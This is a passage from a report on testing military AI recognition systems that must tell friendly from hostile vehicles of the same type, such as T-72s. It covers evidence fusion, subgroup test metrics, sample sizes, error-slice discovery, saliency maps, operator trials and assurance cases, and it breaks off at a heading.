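The simplest way to combine several sources is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each one. Suppose an observer in the sector sees the friendly marking on a T-72 at close range, but the tank does not answer an IFF query. The marking multiplies the odds that the tank is friendly by 40. If 90% of friendly tanks answer and no hostile ones do, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. The odds go from 7/3 to 7/3 × 40 × 0.1, or about 9 to 1, so the tank is about 90% likely to be friendly.

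This calculation needs a likelihood ratio for every source, and in a new war nobody may have measured those ratios. Dempster-Shafer theory can represent that lack of knowledge. It spreads a total weight of 1 over sets of possibilities as well as single ones, so some weight can go to "friendly or hostile" without being divided between the two.

| State of knowledge | Weight on friendly | Weight on hostile | Weight on "friendly or hostile" |
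|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The theory then gives two numbers for each possibility. Belief in "friendly" is the weight that supports it specifically, and plausibility is all the weight that does not rule it out. When nothing is known, belief is 0 and plausibility is 1. When the evidence shows that the two sides are equally likely, both are 0.5. A commander could reasonably look for more information in the first case, while in the second he may already have all that the sensor can give.

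Suppose a half-visible marking puts 0.6 on friendly and 0.4 on "friendly or hostile", and the direction of travel puts 0.5 on hostile and 0.5 on "friendly or hostile". Dempster's rule multiplies the weights in every combination. This gives 0.3 to friendly, 0.2 to hostile and 0.2 to "friendly or hostile", and leaves 0.3 in conflict, where one source supports friendly and the other hostile. The rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, to about 0.43, 0.29 and 0.29. Yager's rule instead moves the conflict to "friendly or hostile", for weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, so an operator would see that half the weight is still undecided.

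Software that must produce a single probability can lose the distinction between "unknown" and "equally likely". A common conversion divides the undecided weight equally between the two sides, so both cases become 50%. This also ignores the base rate. If 70% of the T-72s in the sector are friendly and there is no other evidence about a particular one, 70% friendly is a better estimate than 50%.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) used this theory to classify aircraft from their movement and radar reflection. The researchers worked only with simulated data. They generated 500 flights of 20 seconds for each of eight types, including bombers, airliners, fighters and missiles, and cut each flight into one-second pieces. Three classifiers estimated the type from each piece, and the system put some of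 each classifier's weight on "any of the eight" according to how often that classifier was wrong. It could also put weight on "bomber or airliner" and on "civilian or military helicopter", because these pairs were hard to separate.

The system identified aircraft type with 88% accuracy, compared with 85% for Dempster's standard rule. An answer counted as correct if it named a pair that included the true type, so some of the answers in the 88% leave open whether an aircraft is a bomber or an airliner, which is better for a pilot than a confident mistake. The simulation may have made these two types harder to tell apart than they really are, since both flew at 75 to 105 metres per second, well below an airliner's normal cruising speed.

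The system also labelled aircraft hostile, non-hostile or suspicious with 93% accuracy, but Bhutia and colleagues defined these labels by the aircraft's type and manoeuvre. A fighter that was closing in and pointing at the observer counted as hostile, whichever air force it belonged to. The classifier's inputs also included how often the aircraft met the researchers' rules for labelling attacks, which made the task easier. The 93% therefore measures how well the system reproduced the researchers' definition of a threat, and is not evidence that it can tell which side an aircraft belongs to.

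Combining evidence over time did not always help. A decision tree that judged each second separately was also right 93% of the time, but combining its results with Dempster's rule reduced accuracy to 85%, because old evidence outweighed new evidence after an aircraft changed course. The researchers restored accuracy to 93% by restarting the combination whenever new evidence conflicted too strongly with the old.

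### When two sources are really one

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the sources are independent once we know which side the vehicle is on. Suppose three headquarters pass on the same report of a friendly unit, with a likelihood ratio of 9. Starting from equal odds, the report makes a tank 90% likely to be friendly. Software that counts the report three times multiplies the odds by 729 and displays 99.9%. Dempster's rule also overcounts repeated reports. If a source assigns 0.6 to "friendly" and 0.4 to "friendly or hostile", counting it twice raises the value for "friendly" to 0.84.

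The three classifiers in the aircraft study show a milder form of the problem. Individually, they were right 81%, 76% and 74% of the time. If their errors had been independent, at least two of them would have been right about 87% of the time. Combining them with Dempster's rule gave only 84%, and adding data from the earlier seconds of each flight raised this to 85%. Such small gains would be expected if the same flights were hard for all three classifiers to identify throughout.

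A second observer may help less than an army hopes. If both observers look at the same blurred thermal image and believe that only the enemy has T-72s, they will probably make the same mistake. An observer with a different view, or with a list of the day's friendly movements, is a better check.

The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of two systems that each mistake 10% of friendly vehicles for hostile ones. If the systems are independent, both make the mistake for only 1%. The office warns in a footnote that battle damage could change a vehicle's signature and break its transponder at the same time. If such damage defeated both systems on 5% of friendly vehicles, and the remaining errors were independent, both would fail on about 5.3%. In the sector, that would mean 37 friendly-as-hostile errors instead of 7. Testing each system separately would not reveal this, because each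 would still have an error rate of 10%. Testers would have to try both systems on the same vehicles, including damaged ones, and count how often they fail together.

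## Which tests would expose the failure before deployment?

A few pictures of friendly T-72s are enough to expose a model that labels every friendly T-72 hostile. But developers can test such a model on thousands of images and miss the problem, because their test images usually come from the same collection as their training images and have the same gaps.

### Why an ordinary test repeats the assumption

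The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which advises government test teams, describes the usual procedure. Developers set aside 10 to 30% of their data for testing, train the model on the rest, and check that the portions are statistically similar. Suppose a collection contains 1,500 images of T-72s, all of them hostile. A random 20% of the collection would include about 300 of these images, again all hostile, so a model that labels every T-72 hostile would score 100% on them.

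The guidebook covers part of this danger. It warns that a test set too similar to the training data shows little about how the model will perform in conditions it was not trained for, and that one too different can make the model fail without teaching the testers much. It also notes that a poorly trained model may look effective if the test data are as unrealistic as the training data. It lists measures of similarity as research topics, including combinatorial coverage, which counts the combinations of conditions in a dataset.

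For shared platforms, the simplest check is a table that counts images, with a row for each vehicle type and a column for each side. A zero under "friendly" in the T-72 row exposes the gap before anyone runs the model. Comparing the training images with the test images would not reveal it, because both lack friendly T-72s. Testers need to compare the collection with a list of the vehicles they expect in the sector, including allied vehicles.

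To make that table, they need access to the training data. The Department of Defense notes that standard contract wording on "data" may not cover the images a contractor used for training and testing. It recommends data cards, short documents that record a dataset's origin, purpose and known limitations. A card for a recognition model would be more useful if it also gave the number of vehicles of each type on each side.

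An overall score can hide a model's errors on friendly T-72s even if the test set includes them. In an invented test of 1,000 vehicles, for example, the model labels every T-72 hostile, including the friendly ones.

| Group | Vehicles | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly Leopard 2 | 480 | 475 | 99.0% |
| Hostile T-90 | 200 | 195 | 97.5% |
| Hostile T-72 | 300 | 300 | 100% |
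| Friendly T-72 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% |

The failure is obvious only when testers break the results down by vehicle type and side together. Breaking them down by side alone does not help much, since the model is right about 95% of friendly vehicles and 99% of hostile ones. It is also right about 94% of T-72s when both sides' T-72s are counted together, and its F1 score for the label "hostile" is 0.97.

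The wrong performance target can even reward the failure. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-weapon detector whose contractor earns a bonus for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms to be usable. Similarly, the model in the table would get a perfect score under a contract that paid for finding hostile T-72s.

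### Testing the same type on both sides

The most direct test is to run the model on the same type of vehicle from both armies and measure how often it labels hostile vehicles friendly and friendly vehicles hostile. If the two armies' T-72s have identical signatures, a model that labels 80% of hostile T-72s hostile will also label about 80% of friendly ones hostile. Its error rates are then 20% and about 80%, which add up to about 100%. Moving the model's threshold changes both rates but not their sum. If the sum for a shared type is close to 100%, the model is not separating the two sides' vehicles of that type.

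Developers often plot the same trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It shows, for every threshold, the share of hostile objects the model labels hostile against the share of friendly objects it labels hostile. For identical tanks, the curve is a diagonal line. Testers have to draw it for T-72s alone, because a curve that includes Leopards and T-90s will look excellent.

If the two error rates add up to only 60%, the two sets of images differ in some way, but the difference may be the snow. Matched pairs can help identify it. A Department of Defense guidebook describes a related method, metamorphic testing, for cases where the right output is unknown but people know how a change in the input should affect it. Some changes should alter the output in a known direction, and others should have no effect. The guidebook does not apply the method to allegiance, but it fits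 that problem well.

To check whether a system uses real evidence of allegiance, testers can film one T-72 twice from the same spot, with and without the army's recognition marking. The system's estimated probability that the tank is friendly should be higher with the marking. If the system also uses radio data, testers can keep the image the same and add or remove a friendly position report.

Scoring by pair rather than by image exposes a model that ignores markings. Suppose testers prepare 100 pairs in which the marked tank is friendly and the unmarked one hostile. A model that ignores the marking gives both tanks in a pair the same label, so it labels half the images correctly but never gets both tanks in a pair right. If a pair counts as correct only when both labels are right, this model scores zero, while random guessing would score about 25%.

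The testers should also include pairs of T-72s from opposite armies with no visible difference. A sound model gives both tanks the same probability of belonging to a given army, or reports that it cannot decide. If a model confidently and correctly separates many such pairs, the footage probably differs in some way the testers failed to match, such as video compression.

Testers can check for shortcuts by keeping the vehicle and changing the background. The model that learned to associate snow with hostile tanks would change its label when the same tank moved from snow to grass. Moving a real tank is slow, so testers may prefer to edit the images, but editing leaves traces that can also change the model's labels. They can measure that effect by pasting some tanks onto a different stretch of the same kind of ground. If 90 of 200 labels change when grass replaces snow, and 10 of 200 change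 when grass replaces grass, the snow probably accounts for most of the 90 changes.

A model that labels every T-72 hostile would pass the background test perfectly, because it gives the same label on snow, grass and sand. It would also pass several of the standard checks that the Department of Defense describes:

- Robustness tests make small changes to an input and measure how much the output changes. This model's label would stay the same.
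- A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect the output. It might highlight the turret and hull, which would look reassuring.
- Some systems have a monitor that switches to a more dependable method when an input lies outside the range of the training data. A friendly T-72 looks just like the T-72s in the training data, so the monitor would have no reason to switch.

These checks are useful for finding other faults. But a tester who ran only these could reasonably conclude that the model was stable, used the right part of the picture and gave low confidence when it was likely to be wrong.

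### Changing the place, the proportions and the radio data

Developers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into several portions, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each portion. If they choose the portions at random, cross-validation has the same weakness as a single random split. Testers can instead divide the data so that each portion comes from a different operator, place or campaign.

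Suppose the images come from five campaigns, and T-72s were hostile in four of them and friendly in the fifth, which took place in a desert. If the testers hold out a random portion of the images, the training set will include some of the friendly T-72s, and the model may learn that a T-72 on sand is friendly. If they hold out the whole fifth campaign, the model trains only on hostile T-72s and will probably label the friendly ones hostile. The second test better predicts what would happen if an army joined a new coalition.

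If T-72s were hostile in all five campaigns, holding out one campaign would not show whether the model can tell friendly T-72s from hostile ones. It could still show that the model relies on scenery, as the type-recognition network did in Shaya's radar experiment.

A sweep over base rates shows how a system would perform with different proportions of hostile tanks. It needs no new images. If testers have measured the two error rates for a type, they can calculate the results for any hostile share h:

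accuracy = h · (1 − hostile-as-friendly rate) + (1 − h) · (1 − friendly-as-hostile rate)

The table compares two systems. System A labels every T-72 hostile. System B labels a T-72 friendly if it detects the friendly marking and hostile otherwise. System B's results are based on the earlier close-range figures, in which the marking is visible on 80% of friendly vehicles and 2% of hostile ones.

| Hostile share of T-72s | A: accuracy | A: share of "hostile" labels on friendly tanks | B: accuracy | B: share of "hostile" labels on friendly tanks |
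|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 96% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 89% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 85% | 32% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 82% | 65% |

When 90% of the tanks are hostile, the two systems' accuracies differ by only six points, although System A uses no evidence of allegiance. The sweep also shows that when only 10% of the tanks are hostile, about two thirds of the tanks System B labels hostile are friendly.

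The calculation holds only if the two error rates stay the same everywhere. Mud or a new paint scheme could change them, so testers need to measure them again in new conditions. Some systems let an officer enter an estimate of the base rate, and testers should vary that estimate and the true base rate separately. If the tanks are identical and the estimate is that 30% are hostile, the system will label them all friendly. If 60% are actually hostile, it will be wrong about 60% of them.

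Radio data need a similar test. Suppose a system treats any tank that does not answer an IFF query as hostile. A trial in which every friendly transponder works would not reveal that the system labels a friendly tank hostile when its transponder fails. Testers can record one exercise and replay it many times, removing some replies or delaying the position reports by two minutes. Since only the radio data change, any change in the labels comes from them.

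Some of the replays should remove the IFF replies and the position reports together, because jamming could block both. Without radio data, the system's estimated probability of "hostile" should return to the level that the image and the base rate support. If it rises above that level, the system is treating missing information as evidence of an enemy.

### Which results to report

The Department of Defense recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from the average. Its recommendation mainly concerns failures on unpredictable inputs, which testers have to search for. Failures on equipment that both sides use take less searching, because testers can list the groups in advance, such as friendly T-72s seen from above by a thermal camera, and report the worst group's error rate next to the average.

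With many small groups, though, the worst one can look bad by chance. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% in each of 40 groups, and the testers use 20 vehicles from each. There is a 96% chance that at least one group will show three or more errors, a measured rate of 15% or higher. The testers should check a suspicious group again with new vehicles before drawing a conclusion.

Calibration also needs checking by group. In the test of 1,000 vehicles, 300 of the 320 T-72s were hostile, so a model that gave every T-72 a 94% probability of being hostile would be well calibrated for T-72s as a whole. But suppose 290 of the 320 came from the north and were all hostile, while the other 30 came from the south and only 10 of those were hostile. The 94% would then be too low in the north and far too high in the south, where the right figure is 33%.

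Testers have to group vehicles for this check by what the user will know at the time, such as the vehicle's type, the place and the sensor. They cannot group them by true side, because the hostile share of friendly tanks is zero by definition.

Abstention reduces errors only if the system abstains on vehicles it would otherwise mislabel. A system that abstained whenever its confidence was below 90% would still label every T-72 in this test hostile, because its confidence for T-72s is 94%. If it abstained on all 320 T-72s instead, it would label 680 vehicles and be right about 670 of them, or 98.5%. Testers should report how often the system abstains in each group as well as its accuracy on the rest, because a system could reach a very high accuracy by labelling only the easiest vehicles.

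### How many tanks does a test need?

Suppose a model labels n friendly T-72s and makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
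|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that makes no errors on 60 test tanks could still fail on nearly one friendly T-72 in twenty. With no failures in 300 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1.0%, and a single failure raises it to about 1.6%.

These numbers apply to each group separately. Friendly T-72s made up 2% of the vehicles in the invented test, so testers who sampled at random would need about 15,000 vehicles to get 300 of them. Testers can use far fewer vehicles if they seek out friendly T-72s deliberately and then weight the results by each group's expected share in use.

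Finding a serious failure takes far fewer vehicles than ruling one out. If a model labels every friendly T-72 hostile, testing it on one will reveal the problem. If it mislabels them half the time, the chance that it gets ten in a row right is about one in a thousand. A small army with ten T-72s can therefore detect failures this frequent, but ten tanks are too few to show that a model is safe.

Testers may be tempted to reach 300 by counting video frames. Neighbouring frames show the same tank from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so if the model mislabels one, it will probably mislabel the next. Survey statisticians have a formula for the number of independent observations that such data are worth:

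effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) · r]

where N is the number of frames, m is the number in each video, and r is the correlation between results within a video, from 0 to 1. With 300 frames from three videos and a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is about three. The upper bound after three trials without a failure is 63%, not 1%. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the frames are worth only about 28 independent trials, for a bound of roughly 10%.

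The formula is only a rough guide when a test produces no failures, since testers cannot estimate the correlation from a perfect score. Accuracy can vary a lot between videos, as it did in the footage from Ukraine that Alblas and colleagues used.

A cautious tester would count each tank as one trial, however many frames show it. Even that count may be too high if all the tanks stood on the same training ground on the same afternoon. The resulting bound on the error rate holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled.

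### What official guidance requires

The Department of Defense's guidebook is advisory, but it describes some binding rules. One US directive requires a review before formal development of an autonomous weapon begins. The reviewers must verify that the weapon's design and planned use take account of the risk to "non-targets", which clearly include friendly tanks, and that its developers plan to test it under realistic conditions. Another instruction requires officials to approve data for a specific intended use. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, no official guidance explained how to meet that requirement for machine-learning data.

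The guidebook's chapters on test activities and test practice do not mention equipment that both sides operate. The nearest passage recommends checking whether the data represent how often categories and situations occur together. A tester could apply that check to T-72s and friendly units, but would first have to realise that friendly units may operate T-72s.

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the US Department of the Air Force, treats it as certain that models will meet conditions missing from their training data. It warns that a mislabelled object could affect a targeting decision, and gives the example of an object the model has never seen. But a model may mislabel a friendly T-72 even after seeing thousands of T-72s. The study also found that the department had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI systems.

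According to the study, some developers of self-driving cars record the moments when the human driver and the software disagree, and use them to improve the model. An army could similarly keep the cases in which a soldier and a model disagreed about which side a vehicle belonged to, and add them to its tests. It would have to establish later who was right, which is harder than it is with self-driving cars.

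American, Indian, European and Chinese experts spent nearly two years agreeing on 22 practices for testing military AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, summarises them in *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). Under these practices, test data should come from conditions as close as possible to those of deployment, and test plans should identify possible catastrophic errors. Before a system enters a new operational context, its users should follow a rigorous process to find and correct hazards.

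None of the 22 practices, as CNAS summarises them, mentions shared platforms or allegiance. Several would still apply if an army moved a model to a coalition whose members operate T-72s, because the move would be a new operational context and labelling an ally's tanks hostile could be a catastrophic error. But such general wording helps only if a test planner knows which vehicles the allies bring. If the test plan listed every vehicle type that both sides operate, the check would be much harder to overlook.

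### When the images do not exist

The images these tests need can be hard to get. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, the TNO study of generated training images, notes that access to operational imagery is often restricted, and that covering every viewpoint, distance and configuration is costly or infeasible. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) adds that the US military may hold sensitive data that would help train or test a model but be unable to share them with the company that builds it.

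Synthetic images can fill some of the gaps. In the TNO study, *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, researchers trained an image generator on 8 or 24 real photographs of each of 15 vehicle types and produced 150 new images per type to help train a detector. With 8 real photographs per type, the generated images improved a standard detection score by up to 8.0%. This score was measured on 449 real photographs, so the result does not depend on the generated images being realistic.

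The researchers also made a version in which outlines from 3D models fixed each vehicle's shape and pose while the generator filled in the rest. This could be a convenient way to produce matched pairs that show the same tank in the same pose on different backgrounds. They used the method for training and did not test it for making such pairs.

Generated images cannot show how two armies' tanks differ. In this study, each image's type label came from the generator that produced it. If somebody built one generator for friendly T-72s and another for hostile ones, the labels "friendly" and "hostile" would likewise record only which generator made each image. Any visible differences between the two sets would come from the few photographs behind each generator, including the weather in them, and from what the developers had asked for. A model could learn to separate the two sets perfectly and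 still fail on real tanks.

The Department of Defense explains that a model learns subtle patterns in its data, and nobody knows beforehand which of them will matter. It suggests comparing the main patterns of variation in the synthetic images with those in the real ones, and checking whether the model performs differently on the two. This can expose a poor image generator. But if the real collection contains only hostile T-72s, a synthetic collection that also lacks friendly ones would pass the comparison.

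The objection is also weaker for shared platforms than for other equipment. The friendly-as-hostile rate depends only on how the model labels friendly vehicles, so an army can measure it without any pictures of the enemy. It can film its own T-72s, or an ally's, with the drone it will use in the field, at the height and in the weather it expects there.

Measuring the hostile-as-friendly rate does require hostile vehicles, so the objection has more force here. Captured tanks can help, but they may be few or damaged. The army still needs some estimate of this rate, because a model that labelled every tank friendly would make no friendly-as-hostile errors. If the testers have no hostile T-72s, they should leave that result blank, because a commander could not use a figure measured on T-90s to judge how the model classifies T-72s.

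## What can qualitative judgement show that scores do not?

In the invented test of 1,000 vehicles, the model made 30 errors, 20 of which were friendly T-72s labelled hostile. A table of results by type and side shows these errors but not their cause, which determines what would help. If the images were too blurred, the army could buy a better camera. If the model had learned to associate T-72s with the enemy, sharper images would not correct any of the 20 errors.

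Qualitative judgement is people's reasoned assessment of how and why a model fails. Reviewers examine the errors as a group to work out what could have caused them. They check whether the model relied on evidence that can indicate allegiance, such as a painted symbol, rather than on a hull that both armies use. They also consider which situations outside the test share the same cause. For example, if every BMP-1 troop carrier in the training images belonged to the enemy, the model will probably label an ally's BMP-1s hostile, and no score will reveal this if the test contains no friendly BMP-1s.

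### Reading the errors

The simplest method is to look at the misclassified images together and write down what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people get this right. They trained a model to detect everyday objects in photographs, then showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 images. Some groups were random selections of the model's errors. Software assembled the others by searching for error slices, which are groups of test cases that share a describable property and on which a model fails unusually often.

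For each group, a student wrote a hypothesis, such as that the model misses broccoli on pizza. The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted the description. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

They found enough photographs to check 136 hypotheses, of which 70 (51%) were correct. The share correct was 35% for random errors, 49% for groups from a program called PlaneSpot, and 73% for groups from the program that *Domino* (2022) introduced. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

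Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images were no more likely to be correct. They were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the groups that software had assembled. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the software looks for errors, so it may pick out the few snowy photographs on which the model failed and leave out many on which it succeeded. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool for text data that aims to find every example matching a description, so that developers can check a hypothesis against the model's successes as well as its failures.

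The students were not experts on what the photographs showed, and people who know armoured vehicles might do better with tanks. But nobody can review errors that the test did not produce. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023), which presents another grouping method, lists as a major limitation that the test data must include the kind of error the user wants to find. A person must still work out which feature of the images caused the error.

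A test without friendly T-72s cannot show whether a model mistakes them for enemy tanks, so reviewers should examine some of the correct answers too. If a model assigns 300 tanks to the right army and a tank expert cannot tell how from the same images, the reviewers have good reason to check where the images came from.

### TNO's attempt to automate the grouping

Looking through errors by hand is slow. In September 2026, Alblas and colleagues at TNO reported a test of whether software could do part of the work for military images. Their method is an adaptation of Domino and has five steps:

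1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which ones it gets right.
2. Use a vision-language model to turn each image into an embedding, so that images with similar content lie close together.
3. Subtract from each embedding the average embedding of its class.
4. Group the remaining embeddings into clusters of neighbours.
5. Show ten images from each cluster to a model that can write text, GPT-5 mini, and ask it for up to five words on what they share.

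The subtraction is meant to shift attention from the object to its surroundings. The researchers assume that an embedding is roughly the sum of the two:

e(image) ≈ e(class) + e(surroundings)

Subtracting a class's average mostly removes what its pictures have in common. If a class contains poodles on beaches, sofas and lawns, that is mostly the poodle, because the surroundings largely cancel out in the average. But if every picture of a T-90 shows snow, the subtraction removes the snow as well. The method could therefore miss a background that always accompanies one class, which is the kind of shortcut that reviewers most need to find.

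The researchers began with dogs because vision-language models have seen many pictures of them. Their classifier named the breed correctly in 90% of 887 test photographs. The method found nine clusters, including puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture, but it left 469 photographs (53%) outside any cluster.

In the worst cluster, the classifier got four of 14 photographs wrong, an accuracy of 71%. GPT-5 mini's description of the cluster mentioned cluttered backgrounds, low resolution or blur, and varied lighting. But the low accuracy could be due to chance, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time would get at least four of 14 wrong about 4% of the time, and there were nine clusters in which this could happen. Blur is a plausible cause, and testing the classifier on new blurred photographs would show whether it was responsible.

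Alblas and colleagues then damaged each photograph with one of five faults: simulated snow, simulated rain, motion blur, vertical bars or a blacked-out section. Accuracy fell to 38%. The method sorted every image into one of three clusters: one for snow and rain, one for motion blur and blacked-out sections, and one for nearly all the images with bars. The description of the motion blur cluster included "indoor", which did not fit its images consistently. The method detected the planted faults, but a person would have had to notice that two of the clusters each contained two different faults.

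The results were less useful for military vehicles. The researchers applied the method to the 289 images from three Ukrainian videos, on which accuracy had been 81%, 45% and 88%. It found six clusters, which largely matched the videos, and left 46 images out. One cluster of 57 images, on which accuracy was 44%, came almost entirely from the low-quality second video. Its description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which does not mention the poor quality. The researchers acknowledge that they could have learned as much by checking which video each image came from.

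The vehicle clusters had a better silhouette score (0.83) than the dog clusters (0.67). This score runs from −1 to 1 and rises as images lie closer to their own cluster than to the others. Images from the same video closely resemble each other, so they form tight clusters even if a reviewer learns nothing new from them.

The researchers also combined the Ukrainian images with two other collections, for a total of 2,197 vehicle images. Most of the resulting 22 clusters contained images from only one collection, and descriptions such as "low resolution" recurred. Alblas and colleagues suspect that vision-language models were trained on too few images of military vehicles, and that the vehicles' surroundings varied too little, but their experiments do not separate these possible causes. The researchers suggest subtracting each video's average instead of each class's.

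Another possible weakness is that the same vision-language model both classified the Ukrainian images and produced their embeddings. If the model cannot represent a difference between two vehicles, that difference will be missing from both its labels and the clusters.

Alblas and colleagues conclude that such methods cannot yet replace human reviewers but could help them decide where to look. The study did not test allegiance, so it provides no evidence that the method can find a model that assigns tanks to the wrong army.

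The method might even hide the failure if it were used unchanged on a platform that both sides use. If the classes were vehicle types, the subtraction would remove most of what T-72s have in common, and the researchers told GPT-5 mini in the prompt not to focus on the class. Friendly T-72s labelled "hostile" would probably be scattered among clusters for snow, forest and road, next to hostile T-72s with the same label. Developers would do better to keep the vehicle type in the embedding and count the errors in each cluster by type and side.

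Newer grouping methods may work better, but researchers usually test them on known errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) takes the ten images that a program ranks as most likely to belong to a slice and measures how many belong to a known error slice. *GH-ESD* (2025) offers a collection in which experts marked real failures of object detectors. A program could do well on both and still miss a kind of failure that no expert had thought of.

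### Where the model looked

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. If the map highlights a symbol on a turret, the model may have used the symbol to classify the tank as friendly, or it may have used the shape of the turret underneath.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies in which people worked with saliency maps. Of the 47 that compared the maps with no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% found some harm and 70% found no effect in at least one comparison, as one study could report several outcomes. Evidence of a benefit was most consistent when people were looking for bias in the model, which is what a reviewer does. But the maps also encouraged confirmation bias. Some experts found an apparent problem in a few examples and stopped looking for others.

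A shortcut is harder to find when nobody knows what it might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with X-rays and dog photographs. They planted shortcuts by adding a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and checked that the model changed its label for more than 85% of them to the one paired with the shortcut.

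They then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model. Without a warning about shortcuts, people who saw saliency maps gave faulty models a median rating of 3 and sound ones a 4. People who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty models. Among people who were warned, only one group rejected the faulty models, giving them a median rating of 2. That group had used a different method, which measures how much a model depends on a concept that the user names.

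The maps also highlighted the tag even in models that did not rely on it. They worked worst for the blurred background. They would probably also work poorly for video compression, because it affects the whole image and leaves no single spot to highlight.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Its evidence comes from comparing models with and without a shortcut. An army testing a contractor's model may have no shortcut-free version to compare it with.

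Reviewers can at least check that a map depends on the model by replacing the model's learned numbers with random ones, which should change the map a great deal. *FedXCrop* (2026) did this with a model that recognises crop diseases, using 40 images of apple plants. After the part that makes the final classification was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, another common method, the correlation was still 0.75, so much of what its maps showed came from the image rather than from what the model had learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can pass such checks and still be of no use for the task.

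A map is most useful for giving reviewers ideas to test by changing the images. Li and colleagues measured how much the ground contributes to the recognition of vehicles in radar images. They suspected that models were using each vehicle's brightness relative to the ground. That ratio differed between vehicle types and was similar in the training and test images. When they randomised it, the ground's contribution fell, which supported their explanation. Large models still used the ground's texture, so brightness was only part of the cause.

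### Red teams and operator trials

A red team looks for failures that the developers missed. When both sides use the same equipment, the team should include soldiers who know which vehicles the allies will bring. Someone who has trained with a Czech tank unit might immediately ask what the model does with a friendly T-72.

A red team that finds one mislabelled tank has proved that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur, because red teams deliberately choose difficult cases. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked the right knowledge. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats red teaming as one part of test and evaluation and recommends pairing it with ordinary testing. It also recommends studying how different groups of people use a system in realistic conditions over time.

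An operator trial tests the system with the people who will use it. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman et al., 2024) argues that these people are part of the system and that testers should measure how people and machine perform together. Many designs assume that a person will correct the machine's errors, but according to the paper, this assumption is generally not tested effectively. Operators may also overrule the machine when it is right.

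A system whose AI is 95% reliable can perform worse in use than one whose AI is 90% reliable if its users struggle to correct its errors. Suppose operators catch 10% of the first system's errors and 70% of the second's. The combined accuracy is then 95.5% for the first and 97% for the second. If the second system's operators also overrule 3% of its correct labels, its accuracy falls to 94.3%, below the first system's. Testers cannot work out from the model's score how often operators will catch its errors or overrule its correct labels.

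When both sides use identical T-72s, an operator who sees only the image given to the model cannot reliably correct its label. A trial should therefore give operators the other information they would have in the field, such as a list of nearby friendly units, and record whether they consult it. A second group should do the same task without the model. If the operators with the model label more friendly T-72s hostile than those without it, the model is making their judgement worse. Adding a saliency map would require a separate comparison, because Müller found that these maps can make people more likely to accept wrong predictions.

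Helmer and colleagues expect most trials to have tens of participants at best, too few to measure rare errors. But testers can interview every participant. An operator might explain that he took "97%" to mean the chance that the tank was hostile, when it was the model's score for "T-72". Designers can learn of a fault in the display from one such answer and fix it, even if nobody knows how many other operators would misread the display.

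### Putting the argument in writing

After these reviews, somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the planned use, and an assurance case sets out the reasoning. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. In the paper's framework, the main claim is that the system will do its job within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks. Developers divide this into smaller claims, gather evidence for each, and submit the argument for review and acceptance.

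For a recognition model, one of the smaller claims might be that no friendly unit in the sector operates a vehicle type that the model always labels hostile. The evidence would be a list of the units' vehicles and the model's test results for each type. If the model always labels T-72s hostile and a Czech unit with T-72s joins the force, the claim becomes false, although every test score is unchanged. An officer who knows about the claim can see that the system needs another review. Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes to the system and when someone identifies a new risk.

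A well-organised argument can still be wrong. If its author does not know that the Czechs have T-72s, the claim will look sound, so at least one reviewer needs to know this. The framework also leaves acceptable error rates and test methods to the developers, and Kapusta and colleagues say that it needs more detail before programmes can apply it.

### A worked case

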